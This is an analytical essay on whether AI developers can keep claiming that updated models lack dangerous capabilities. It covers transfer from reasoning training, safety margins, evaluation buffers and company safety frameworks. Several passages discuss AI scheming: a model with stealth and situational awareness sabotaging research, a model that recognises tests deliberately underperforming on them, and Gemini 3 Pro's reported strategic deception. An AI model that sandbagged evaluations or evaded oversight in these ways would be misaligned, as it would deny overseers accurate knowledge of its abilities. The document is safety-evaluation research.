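Manipulation scores changed the least across versions, but the test could have missed a fairly large change. An odds ratio of 3.6 has a 95% range of roughly 2.4 to 5.4, assuming the invented shares above and the 3 Pro study's sample of 421 people who talked to a model and 189 who read flashcards. A model that was a third better at changing minds could easily get the same result. The 3.6 is also the highest of several measures of belief change, so two models could both score 3.6 and differ on the others. In a March post, Google DeepMind (2026) still called its manipulation threshold exploratory.

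The one change was that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when told only to help somebody decide. Google DeepMind found no sign that this made it more effective, and a claim that a model lacks this ability depends only on effectiveness.

OpenAI's results are similar for written arguments. For its o1 system card, people rated replies to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds. OpenAI placed both o1 and the older GPT-4o at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human writers, although o1 was well ahead on virology troubleshooting. However, OpenAI's reasoning models did better than GPT-4o in a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word. That game rewards planning over several turns, but the model being tricked may be easier or harder to fool than a person.

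*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, is the largest study of the question. The researchers had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Post-training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had more effect than increasing the model's size or tailoring its arguments to the listener. The gains came largely from including more information, some of it false. The study did not test training on mathematics or code, so it cannot settle whether reasoning training makes models more persuasive. It does show that models can become much more persuasive when a developer trains for it, so the flat Gemini row does not mean that the models have reached a ceiling. A company that trains a chatbot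 on which answers people prefer could make it more persuasive without meaning to.

### A claim that rests on two abilities

The scheming case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on two rows of the table at once. Write $H$ for severe harm by scheming, $S$ for stealth at the level of the best humans and $A$ for basic situational awareness. The argument is then

$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

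The company argued that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, and that the model lacks at least one of them. It considered harm through sabotage of code, research and decisions. It supported the first claim with threat modelling and researchers' views, and the second with the stealth and situational-awareness tests.

The structure appeals to developers who update their models often, because if an update improves one ability, the conclusion still follows as long as the other is missing.

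*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also disputes the requirement for both abilities, using two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change passed ordinary checks and caused the damage, although nobody had hidden anything.

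The CrowdStrike example is a strong objection. Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The Knight Capital example does not meet that definition. Both events were accidents, though, and Google DeepMind could answer that a model that caused harm on purpose, and kept trying, would need to avoid notice. That answer is much more convincing for a long campaign of sabotage than for a single act.

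The company had concluded that expert stealth was necessary because, in its view, oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their employers. The reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy to support this. They added that AI systems work faster than employees, run in many copies that may make the same mistake, and can produce more than people have time to check.

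They also faulted the case for not specifying whether "the model" includes tools, long-term memory and surrounding software, or whether "internal deployment" means Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also treats each ability as present or absent, when a model may have part of one. This last fault matters most for a claim that has to hold after model updates, because the change in situational awareness between 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro was partial, and the argument doesn't account for partial changes.

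### What the gain in situational awareness does to the argument

Google DeepMind concluded that 3.1 Pro had not reached its alert threshold, because the model was still inconsistent on the other situational-awareness challenges. By that assessment, both abilities are still missing and the argument holds, but it now depends more on the model's lack of stealth.

Suppose a developer puts the chance that its model has expert stealth at 10% and the chance that it has basic situational awareness at 20%. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 2%. If an update then makes situational awareness certain, the chance of both rises to 10%, even though the stealth scores have not changed. The logic is as valid as before, and a developer who checks only whether one ability is still missing would not notice the increase.

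The two abilities are also unlikely to be independent. Google DeepMind had grouped both under one heading, instrumental reasoning. If whatever raises one tends to raise the other, the chance of a model having both was always above 2%. In the extreme case where every model with stealth also has situational awareness, that chance was 10% from the start, and requiring the second ability gave no extra protection.

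Unlike the other gains in the table, an improvement in situational awareness also makes low scores on other tests, such as stealth, less trustworthy, because a model that recognises a test can do badly on purpose. The reviewers had already objected that Google DeepMind had not ruled out such underperformance. In some of 3 Pro's test transcripts, the company found that the model clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment, but it found no case in which the model held back. That is reassuring about 3 Pro, but 3.1 Pro is better at the kind of reasoning that holding back would require, so the check needs repeating for the newer model, including on the biology, cyber and AI research tests.

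Google DeepMind has also used the scheming argument in practice. Outside testers found that 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. Three months later, its successor almost always solved three challenges that no model had solved reliably before. The reviewers note that the 2025 case was supposed to hold for a model's immediate successors for about four months, so a claim made for 3 Pro on the same terms would still have applied at that point.

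In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear below its main thresholds. One of these levels covers stealth and situational awareness together. The company may release a model that has reached this level if the safeguards are good enough, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would lead to harm. That judgement is an argument from trustworthiness, which the company can use when it can no longer argue that the model lacks these abilities.

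### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the executive summary of the model's safety report, which lists three areas where Google cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching a threshold: cyberattack, biological weapons, and stealth and situational awareness. Manipulation is not on the list. Mowshowitz also reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results.

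Argon is a poor test of transfer in cyber. *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*, a report in the Hindustan Times, quotes Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, as saying that the company trained Argon to be highly capable at cybersecurity defence, including finding and validating vulnerabilities. That training bears directly on any claim that the model cannot carry out cyberattacks. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes the model as built for coding, office work and cyber defence, and does not list stealth or situational awareness among its purposes. A developer might therefore have argued that earlier inability claims about those two abilities carried over to Argon, but Google can no longer say with confidence that Argon is well short of the level it set in April. Argon is a new model rather than an update to 3.1 Pro, however, so the change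 may have other causes.

Google DeepMind has moved away from relying on a benchmark to assess AI research skills. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of the company's own research, which finds that some parts are becoming automated, with people still involved, but that the process as a whole has not accelerated significantly. Anthropic made a similar change when Claude Opus 5 outgrew most of its research tasks. A company's own pace of work is more direct evidence of the harm in question than a score on five engineering problems, but this evidence lags behind the model because staff need time to learn what a new version can do.

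### Whether anyone could have named the flat fields in advance

In the Gemini models, the abilities that one round of reasoning gains left unchanged were not the ones that a later round left unchanged. Deep Think, which had extra reasoning training, took the 2.5 family over the alert threshold in biology, but its situational awareness stayed on a par with earlier models and its AI research score was about the same as 2.5 Pro's. From 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, situational awareness and AI research ability rose, while biology stayed below the alert threshold, which the company had by then redefined.

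Reasoning from shared skills does better. It correctly predicts gains in AI research, which is largely programming, and in situational awareness, because a model that works through long tasks has to notice what is blocking it. But it would also have predicted a gain in stealth, which the outside reviewers argue draws on creativity, structured thinking and planning, and 3.1 Pro did about as well on the stealth tests as 3 Pro. Those tests may also need a skill that the update did not improve, or four challenges may be too few to show a modest gain. Argon's results make the second explanation more plausible, since the company now has doubts about stealth and situational awareness together.

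Manipulation is the only field where a developer could have given a reason in November 2025 to expect little gain from reasoning training. No program can check whether an argument moves a person, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model no direct practice at it. Almost a year earlier, OpenAI had found that o1 was no better than GPT-4o at written persuasion. The February result was consistent with the prediction, though the test's wide margin of error makes this weak support. Developers would have to state that the prediction covers only training on mathematics, code and similar problems, and no longer applies once an update includes training on what people find convincing or agreeable. Most commercial updates include some training on people's preferences, so a developer would have to show that this part was too small to matter, or repeat the test with human participants.

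## Arguing from a safety margin instead of from the update's target

A developer who cannot predict which dangerous abilities an update will affect can still accept that training in mathematics or code raises scores in other domains, and try to show that the rise is too small to take the model over the capability threshold. This is better than the carry-over argument, which only lists the training subjects, because other people can check the size of the rise.

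### The margin inequality

Write $s$ for the old score in the dangerous field, $T$ for the threshold, $e$ for the amount by which the old test may have understated the model, and $g$ for the points that the update added in the subject it trained. The transfer ratio $\rho$ is the number of points the dangerous score rises for each of those points. The claim still holds if

$$\rho\,g + e < T - s.$$

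The right-hand side is the safety margin. Suppose a model scored 45 on a biology test with a threshold of 60, so the margin is 15 points. Suppose also that the score could be 5 points too low, and that an update then raised the model's mathematics score by 20 points.

| Transfer ratio | Gain in biology | Gain plus error | Inability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 11 | Holds, with 4 points to spare |
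| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | Margin exactly used up |
| 0.8 | 16 | 21 | Fails by 6 points |

The break-even ratio is $(15-5)/20 = 0.5$. A developer can publish this figure without knowing the true ratio, and critics can debate whether a ratio of 0.5 is plausible. Larch had a margin of 22 points and gained 29 points in mathematics, so with the same error its break-even ratio would be about 0.59.

The controlled experiments on small open models gave ratios from below zero to about three-quarters, a range too wide to settle a claim that fails above 0.5. A developer could get better estimates from its own history by testing its models in the dangerous field before and after each update. Suppose five past updates gave ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The claim holds at the average of 0.3 but fails at 0.6. A safety argument that fails for one update in five is not much use, so the developer has to put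 the high end of the range into the inequality.

Successive updates also use up the same margin. At a ratio of 0.3, an update that adds 20 points in mathematics uses 6 points of margin. A second such update brings the total to 12, and with the error of 5 the claim is false, although each update would have passed on its own. The developer should therefore add up gains since the last version that testers measured in the dangerous field, not since the last release.

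The choice of mathematics test matters too. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Dividing that lead by its lead on the AIME gives a ratio of 1.18, while dividing it by its lead on olympiad problems gives 0.45. The AIME ratio is higher because Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 88% on that test, which left little room for improvement. Deep Think scored 99.2%, so the next update can add at most 0.8 points, and the inequality would predict almost no transfer however much the model's reasoning improved. A developer needs a test in the trained subject on which the model still scores well below the maximum, and has to use that test for both the ratio and the gain.

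### Tasks with many steps

A ratio measured on single questions can badly understate the gain on a long task. If a model completes each of a task's eight steps with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^8$. This is about 17% at $p = 0.8$ and 43% at $p = 0.9$, so a 10-point gain on each step becomes a 26-point gain on the task. If a 20-point gain in mathematics had produced this improvement, a developer who tested single steps would report a ratio of 0.5, but the ratio for the whole task would be 1.3.

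The ratio also changes as the model improves. When a weaker model's success rate per step rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.4% to 1.7%, a ratio of about 0.06 for the same 20-point gain in mathematics. A developer who kept using that ratio would later be wrong by a factor of twenty. Several updates could pass without any visible change on the long task before one takes the model most of the way to the threshold.

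One remedy is to state the margin per step. Completing all eight steps 60% of the time requires a success rate of $0.6^{1/8} \approx 0.94$ on each step. A model at 0.8 is therefore 14 points short per step, while its whole-task score of 17% is 43 points below the 60% threshold. This calculation assumes equally hard steps. If one step is much harder than the rest, the developer needs to know whether the update trained that step in particular.

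The same difficulty affects tests of any length. For each of many benchmarks, Epoch AI fits a curve that gives the expected score at each level of general ability. The same rise in ability changes the score a lot where the curve is steep and barely at all where it is flat. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that equal steps on a benchmark need not be equal steps in ability. A transfer ratio is the slope between two such scales at one point, and a developer who uses it for a much stronger model assumes the slope has stayed the same.

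### Google DeepMind's safety buffer

Google DeepMind also argues from a margin, but uses it to cover the time between tests. When it introduced its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2024) said it would run early-warning tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a capability threshold. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro calls this a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the capability threshold. It tests at fixed intervals and also when it detects a significant jump in ability. The assumption doesn't depend on which subjects the training covers, so it avoids the main weakness of the carry-over argument.

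The assumption does require progress to stay below a certain rate. Write $A$ for the alert threshold, $m$ for the number of months between tests and $v$ for the monthly rise in the dangerous score. For a model that has just tested below $A$, the buffer works if

$$v\,m + e < T - A.$$

With an alert threshold of 50, a capability threshold of 60, an error of 5 and a test every six months, the score may rise by at most 0.83 points a month. Google DeepMind's card does not give the interval between tests. Google DeepMind also says its alert thresholds may draw on expert assessments and other information, and one expert judgement cannot be subtracted from another. Outsiders therefore cannot work out what rate of progress the buffer allows.

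Where researchers measure ability by the length of task a model can complete, the calculation is different because growth is exponential. If the length doubles every $d$ months, the buffer lasts

$$d \,\log_2 (T/A)$$

months. Suppose a company sets its alert threshold at 4-hour security tasks and its capability threshold at 16-hour ones, which is two doublings. At the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025, a doubling every 8 months, the buffer would last 16 months. At its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months, it would last just over 9. A company that tested once a year would have been safe on the older estimate and unprotected on the newer one without having changed anything itself.

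Google DeepMind's record so far is mixed. In cyber, the buffer gave a long warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released more than seven months later, was still below the capability threshold in the company's judgement, although it was much better at the hard challenges. In biology and chemistry, Deep Think was a much closer call. The buffer held in hindsight, but a buffer is supposed to show that a model is safe at the time of release, and Google DeepMind did not know that when it released Deep Think.

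If progress is too fast for the buffer, the company's 2026 framework allows it to test more often or adjust the alert thresholds. It may also reset an alert threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the capability threshold. A reset is reasonable when the first threshold was needlessly low, but each upward reset shrinks the distance $T - A$ and leaves less warning for the next model.

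Google DeepMind allows for the limits of its threat modelling and tests when it decides whether a model has reached the capability threshold itself. It calls this allowance a safety margin, but it corresponds to $e$ in the inequality, not $T - s$. If the evidence leaves room for doubt, the company says it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached the threshold and applies safeguards.

Testing at fixed intervals suits steady progress, but updates improve capabilities in jumps. The rule about testing after a jump is meant to cover this, but a developer first has to notice the jump. If that required the full set of dangerous-capability tests, the rule would save no work, so developers look for a signal that takes less work to measure.

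### General ability as a warning sign

General ability is the easiest candidate to use, because developers already measure it at every release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the large AI companies, recommends benchmarks in mathematics, science and problem-solving that correlate strongly with performance in specialised fields. Ideally, developers could then infer a model's ability in a high-risk field without exhaustive testing in that field. How well this works depends on how closely dangerous-capability scores follow general ability.

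Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave an early answer in *Safetywashing*, which investigated whether safety benchmarks merely measure general ability. They scored 26 chat models on ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and MedQA. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to the same mean and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's value on that combination was its capabilities score, which accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the rescaled scores.

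They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by results on WMDP, a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge. The correlations were negative because they counted a high WMDP result as less safe: −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. Models with more general ability therefore tended to know more of the hazardous material. By comparison, the ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

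Ren and colleagues also found that people's verbal arguments about which safety properties are separate from general ability were a poor guide to the measured correlations. This is evidence against the carry-over argument, which relies on the same kind of reasoning about mathematics and biology, and against trusting an index without measurement.

If the usual formula applies, a correlation of 0.875 leaves about 23% of the variance in the dangerous scores unexplained, and the typical error in predicting one model's score is about 48% of the standard deviation across models. If that standard deviation were 15 points on a biology test, a prediction from general ability would typically miss by about 7 points, which is more than the measurement error in the worked example and about half of its margin.

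The figure should be discounted further because the models ranged from one with half a billion weights to some of the largest open models of the time, and almost any two tests will rank such a mixture similarly. WMDP's multiple-choice format also rewards picking the longest answer, so part of the correlation may come from test-taking skill.

Later work has mostly measured how ordinary benchmarks relate to one another. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between its benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these correlations, since models released years apart rank in the same order on nearly every benchmark. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, measured how much release dates contribute to this pattern. Among 96 model configurations with results on all twelve benchmarks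 studied, one component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and release date alone explained about half of the differences between models on the leading factor.

The margin argument concerns one model before and after one update. A comparison across many models shows that newer ones are better at both mathematics and biology, but it cannot show whether improving a given model's mathematics also improves its biology, because each company may have trained its newer models in both.

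Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer can only improve them all together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce almost the same benchmark tables. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view because of a second, weaker pattern in its data. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their general ability predicts on tasks that involve operating a computer, and worse on vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's known priorities.

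A developer cannot rely on both the general index and the carry-over argument. In a deep world, the index would predict dangerous ability well, but training aimed at mathematics would also improve biology, so the carry-over argument would fail. In a contingent world, a targeted update might leave biology unchanged, but the index would then rise without any gain in biology, or biology would improve through work that the index did not measure. The controlled experiments suggest something in between, since training on one subject raised scores in others by very different amounts.

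### What a general index would miss

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI ability, the benchmarks fall into five clusters: coding, mathematics, work as an agent, knowledge and writing. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

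None of the five clusters tests laboratory technique, stealth or manipulation of people. A developer could improve these abilities through training with little change in the index, as the study of political persuasion with 77,000 people showed for persuasion. A sharp gain in one field would also have little effect on the index. In a plain average of 39 benchmarks, a 30-point jump on one of them raises the average by less than a point. Epoch AI doesn't use a plain average, but any summary of many tests will shrink the effect of a change in one.

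The index can miss new functions entirely. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may gain a qualitatively new function, such as computer use or extended reasoning, without scoring higher on traditional benchmarks. It advises developers to ask specialists whether the new function changes how dangerous the model is.

Zhu's results show that a single index loses some information about a model's abilities, but not much. When Zhu predicted a model's score on one benchmark from its results on the others, three factors explained an additional 4% or so of the variance compared with one factor under the best-fitting statistical methods, but did worse than one under another family of methods. These benchmarks included proxies for paid professional work, but none measured dangerous ability. The loss might be larger for a skill like exploit writing, in which Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differed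 widely despite similar general scores.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch AI index, which includes unpublished benchmarks. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows a clear trend over time until Mythos Preview rises above it. Ramez Naam did not regard this as an acceleration, because he calculated that on Epoch AI's scale Mythos Preview had only moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. Mowshowitz thinks the right comparison is between Claude models. He is surely right if the index is meant as a warning sign, because a safety margin is specific to one developer's models and a competitor's lead does not make it larger.

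Anthropic's index therefore rose above its trend with the same model whose exploit skills had jumped, so it would have worked as a warning. But the index measures general ability, so nobody could have used it to work out how large the rise in working Firefox exploits was.

A better design would use different predictors for different dangers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes training a forecasting model on past experiments with people, then using it to estimate the uplift from a new minor version based on benchmark scores alone. The predictors might be graduate-level biology exams and reliable instruction-following for biology, and coding ability and exploit-writing challenges for cyberattacks. Developers would keep human trials for spot checks and for versions whose forecast crossed a set limit. This is sensible, but it requires uplift data from several models, and trials are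 rare. The laboratory trial with novices had so few successes in either group that a forecasting model could learn almost nothing from it.

Simpler methods also have problems when they use too few models. *Safety, or Just Capability* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, found that one safety measure's correlation with MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models tested but 0.16 across twenty. A company that fits a line through its own last eight releases could easily find a similarly misleading correlation.

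An index is more useful for showing that a developer should retest than for showing that it need not. Suppose that among a company's past models, each extra index point went with 2 extra points on its biology test, and individual models scored up to 8 points above or below that trend. For a model that scored 45, an update that added 3 index points would give a forecast of 51 and an upper end of 59, just under the threshold of 60. An update that added 4 would give an upper end of 61, and the developer should retest. An upper end of 59 does not prove that the claim holds, since the trend comes from differences between models and may not describe the effect of one update.

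The Frontier Model Forum gives similar advice without calculations. When a model is far from a threshold, developers may accept a modest gain over a tested model without a detailed assessment, because even a large error would not bring the model close to danger. Near the threshold, a small gain on a benchmark could mean real progress towards it. Some companies are trying to apply the margin argument by testing one snapshot of a model in detail, then using automated measures to check that later changes stay within limits. The Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable.

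### Barnett and Thiergart's objection

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) challenge the basis of this reasoning, arguing that a test can establish only a lower limit on ability. If a model completes a task, testers know it has that ability, but if it fails, somebody else may get it to succeed with better software, more training or another way of using it. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in one test. When another team put the same model in a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

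In the inequality, $s$ is therefore too low by an unknown amount, so $T - s$ is the largest the safety margin could be. An error term of 5 points covers noise in the test but not the effect of a better scaffold, which in this example added 66 points, more than any margin discussed here.

Barnett and Thiergart also deny that tests can reliably forecast ability, and they mention Google DeepMind's buffer by name. A buffer depends on some measurable warning ability that appears well before the dangerous one. If the gap between the two is smaller than the developer thinks, the model could cross both thresholds between tests. Both abilities could also arrive together because they share a cause, and better general reasoning is an obvious candidate. An update that improves reasoning might raise the warning test score and the dangerous ability at the same time, leaving the developer no time to act.

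The best reply starts from Barnett and Thiergart's concession that, for misuse by people, a developer needs to know only what a particular kind of attacker could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do. Testers can in principle find this out if they are better than the attacker at bringing out the model's abilities. They can have advantages such as a version of the model without refusal training, permission to fine-tune it, and expert colleagues. Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument but say that current tests fall well short of what it requires. They also point out that testers lose their advantage if the weights leak, since the attacker can then do whatever the testers did.

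The forecasting objection is also weaker when the developer can still test the updated model before release. The developer then uses the margin argument only to decide which tests to run first, and a later test can correct a wrong forecast. If the developer relies on the forecast and releases the model without testing it, the objection applies in full.

The reply does not cover harm by a model acting on its own. A scheming model might use abilities that no tester had found, and it might deliberately do badly on tests, so it is not enough for developers to be better at elicitation than human attackers. The reply also does not help against governments with large budgets and their own specialists, because developers cannot easily estimate how good those governments are at elicitation.

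For a claim about a limited attacker, the developer can account for the objection in the inequality by increasing $e$. It could add the amount by which outsiders improved its earlier models' scores in the year after release to the statistical error. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving room for such improvements or treating results as valid only for a limited time. In the worked example, raising the allowance from 5 points to 10 lowers the break-even ratio from 0.5 to 0.25. The claim previously held at a transfer ratio of 0.3, but the total is now $6 + 10 = 16$ points, which exceeds the margin of 15, so the developer has to test the model again.

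## What developers' frameworks and the law require after an update

A developer that relies on its own estimate of the safety margin also decides for itself whether to test an updated model. Published rules are meant to limit that freedom. The large AI companies have each issued a safety framework, which sets out when the company will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do about the results. The European Union and some American states have added legal duties.

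The main rules about updates depend on how much the model has improved, not on the subject of the new training, so they don't write the carry-over argument into policy. However, most of them let the developer decide how much improvement is enough. Google's current rule also lets the company decide whether an improvement matters for a particular danger, and a developer can use the carry-over argument in making that decision.

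### Google's two conditions

Google assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company, though it may skip this for low-risk releases, such as giving access to a few trusted testers. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, Google DeepMind promised a further assessment if a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

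Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, adds a second condition, that Google DeepMind believes the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reported on 23 September that version 3.1 was still the newest.

Staff check the first condition after each round of post-training. They consider where the new version came from, its size, the kinds of input it accepts and its scores on general benchmarks, and compare it with the last checkpoint that was fully assessed. That checkpoint is a better baseline than the last release because small gains can add up. Google gives no figure for a "material" increase, but if the threshold were 5 points on some benchmark, two updates in a row could each add 3 points without either counting as material compared with the release before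 it. The second would still be 6 points above the last assessed version.

The first condition does not depend on the subject of the training. Larch gained 29 points in competition mathematics, which its developer could hardly call immaterial.

Larch's developer could go wrong on the second condition. It could accept that the model had improved a great deal and still conclude that better mathematics did not undermine the case for accepting the biology risk, because the update contained no biology. Under version 3.0, the same gain would have been enough to require a new assessment. The new condition has a sensible purpose, since a company should not have to repeat weeks of work with biologists because a model has become better at translation. But it assumes that staff can tell which improvements matter for which dangers, and evidence from training experiments suggests that they often cannot.

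Google partly makes up for this by allowing staff to check the second condition with light versions of the dangerous-capability tests, including the automated ones. If Larch's developer did this, it would measure the new biology score directly instead of guessing. But Google says only that it "may" run these tests, so it could also reach its decision by argument alone.

The rule for later versions matters more because of how Google defines a model. According to Rijo, Google treats checkpoints and versions as one model if their base capabilities come from the same foundational training run. A version released a year later, after many rounds of reinforcement learning on the same pretrained network, would therefore still count as a later version and would get the full tests only if it met both conditions.

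Google also treats models above and below a threshold differently. For models that have reached one, Google lists possible "capability improvements after the risk assessment" among the factors to consider in judging whether the safeguards are adequate. If a model has reached no threshold, Google deems its risk acceptable, and only the alert thresholds and the rule for later versions guard against further gains.

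frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judges that the new version improves the framework overall, but that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The second condition adds to that reliance, because outsiders cannot see what the company believed about an update unless it publishes its reasons.

### Gemini 3 Pro: full tests on an earlier version

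Google applied the older, single condition to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind ran its full set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests on "a similar earlier version" of the model and concluded from the results that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the capability threshold. Outside testers also used an earlier version. Google then compared the final version with the earlier one on automated benchmarks (including general ability, coding, reasoning and multilingual use) and found no material change in capability.

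Version 3.0 required nothing more, but as a precaution Google ran limited additional tests on the final version of the model, looking for changes that would call for a full re-evaluation. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify one.

This approach is much better than the carry-over argument because Google looked for a change in the dangerous field itself. It is also a reasonable way to save effort when two versions are close together in development.

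Larger tests would make the result more reassuring, but Google does not give the size of its extra tests. Suppose Larch's developer gave the May version the same 120 biology questions as the March version. For scores near 38%, the standard error of the difference between two versions is at most about 6 points, so the developer might easily miss a true gain of 6 points and would reliably notice only a gain of 12 or more. That test would be precise enough for a model with a margin of 22 points, but not for one with a margin of 10. Google presumed that the earlier result still held, so it would have kept that result even if its tests were too small to detect a change.

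The kind of test also matters, because if the final version of Gemini 3 Pro had become better at guiding a user through a long procedure, multiple-choice questions might not have shown it. Google's published multiple-choice scores for biology and chemistry are from that final version, and they may be part of the limited additional testing. For Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, however, the exercise with 15 experts contributed most to the decision that the model had reached the alert threshold.

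### The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think

In February 2026, Google released a major upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think without publishing any safety results. It advertised scores of 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. Google offered the upgrade to subscribers on its most expensive plan and gave some researchers, engineers and companies early access to use it in their own software.

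Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, who asked whether he had missed the system card. Calvin wrote that with such a dramatic jump in capability, it "seems nuts if they just didn't do one". He also objected to the incentives, arguing that a company that discloses nothing should not escape criticism when others are criticised for the risks they disclose.

Mowshowitz reports that Google, after correcting its first statement, said the upgrade's increased capability did not technically trigger the framework's requirements. Google also said it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz welcomed the tests but thought it unacceptable to say they were not required and to publish them late.

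Google's position is hard to reconcile with version 3.0, which was in force at the time. The upgrade ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2. That seems clearly to be a material increase in performance. Google might have reasoned that Deep Think was a way of running a model and not a new version of one. That would explain its position but reveal a gap in the rule, because users would get the extra ability whichever part of the system it came from. It would not explain why Google released a model with new weights to the public before publishing any safety results.

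Version 3.1, published two months later, would make the same position easier to defend, because Google could concede that the gain was material but argue that it did not undermine the case for accepting the risks.

Soon afterwards, Google DeepMind reported a full evaluation that concentrated on Deep Think mode in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In biology and chemistry, the model could give highly accurate and usable information, but its instructions for critical stages were not novel, complete or detailed enough to significantly help attackers with low to medium resources. The model stayed below the alert thresholds in every field except cyber, where Gemini 3 Pro had already reached one.

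The results supported Google's judgement about the risk, but they do not answer Calvin's objection, because when the upgrade came out nobody outside the company could know what the tests had found, or even whether Google had run them. Mowshowitz also criticised the card, which gives a short summary for each field and refers readers to the report on Gemini 3 Pro for more detail. That report can explain Google's methods, but it dates from November and so does not include the February results.

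Google also takes a shortcut in the card by reporting no separate biology results for Gemini 3.1 Pro in its ordinary mode. The reasoning is presumably that Deep Think is the stronger mode, so if it stays below a threshold, the ordinary mode does too. This is better than the carry-over argument because it infers the weaker system's limits from the stronger one's. But Deep Think was no stronger than the ordinary mode in Google's own cyber results, which undermines the inference. A developer should therefore check in each field that the configuration it tested is the stronger one.

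### Anthropic's periodic reports

Anthropic relies more on scheduled reporting. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover all the models that Anthropic offers to the public on a date no more than 30 days before publication, and describe the evidence about each model's capabilities, including test results. Anthropic may discuss similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

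A regular report would eventually include Larch's May version, whatever the update was about. If the last report had come out in March, just after the biology tests, the next would be due by September, about four months after the new version reached users. The developer would have to present its evidence about biology, but it could treat the two versions as similar and present the March results again. Whether the change showed up in the report would depend on how seriously the developer took its duty to justify grouping the two versions.

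The policy also requires an analysis between reports when Anthropic releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. The rule lists three risks: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Like Google's first condition, it applies regardless of the subject the model was trained on.

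The comparison with every analysed model leaves a gap. Suppose a company sells a large model with strong biology skills and strict safeguards, and a smaller model with lighter safeguards because tests found that it lacked the dangerous ability. A mathematics update might double the smaller model's biology score without making it more capable than the large one. The rule would not require a new analysis, even though the claim that the smaller model lacks the ability would now be false and its lighter safeguards would no longer be justified.

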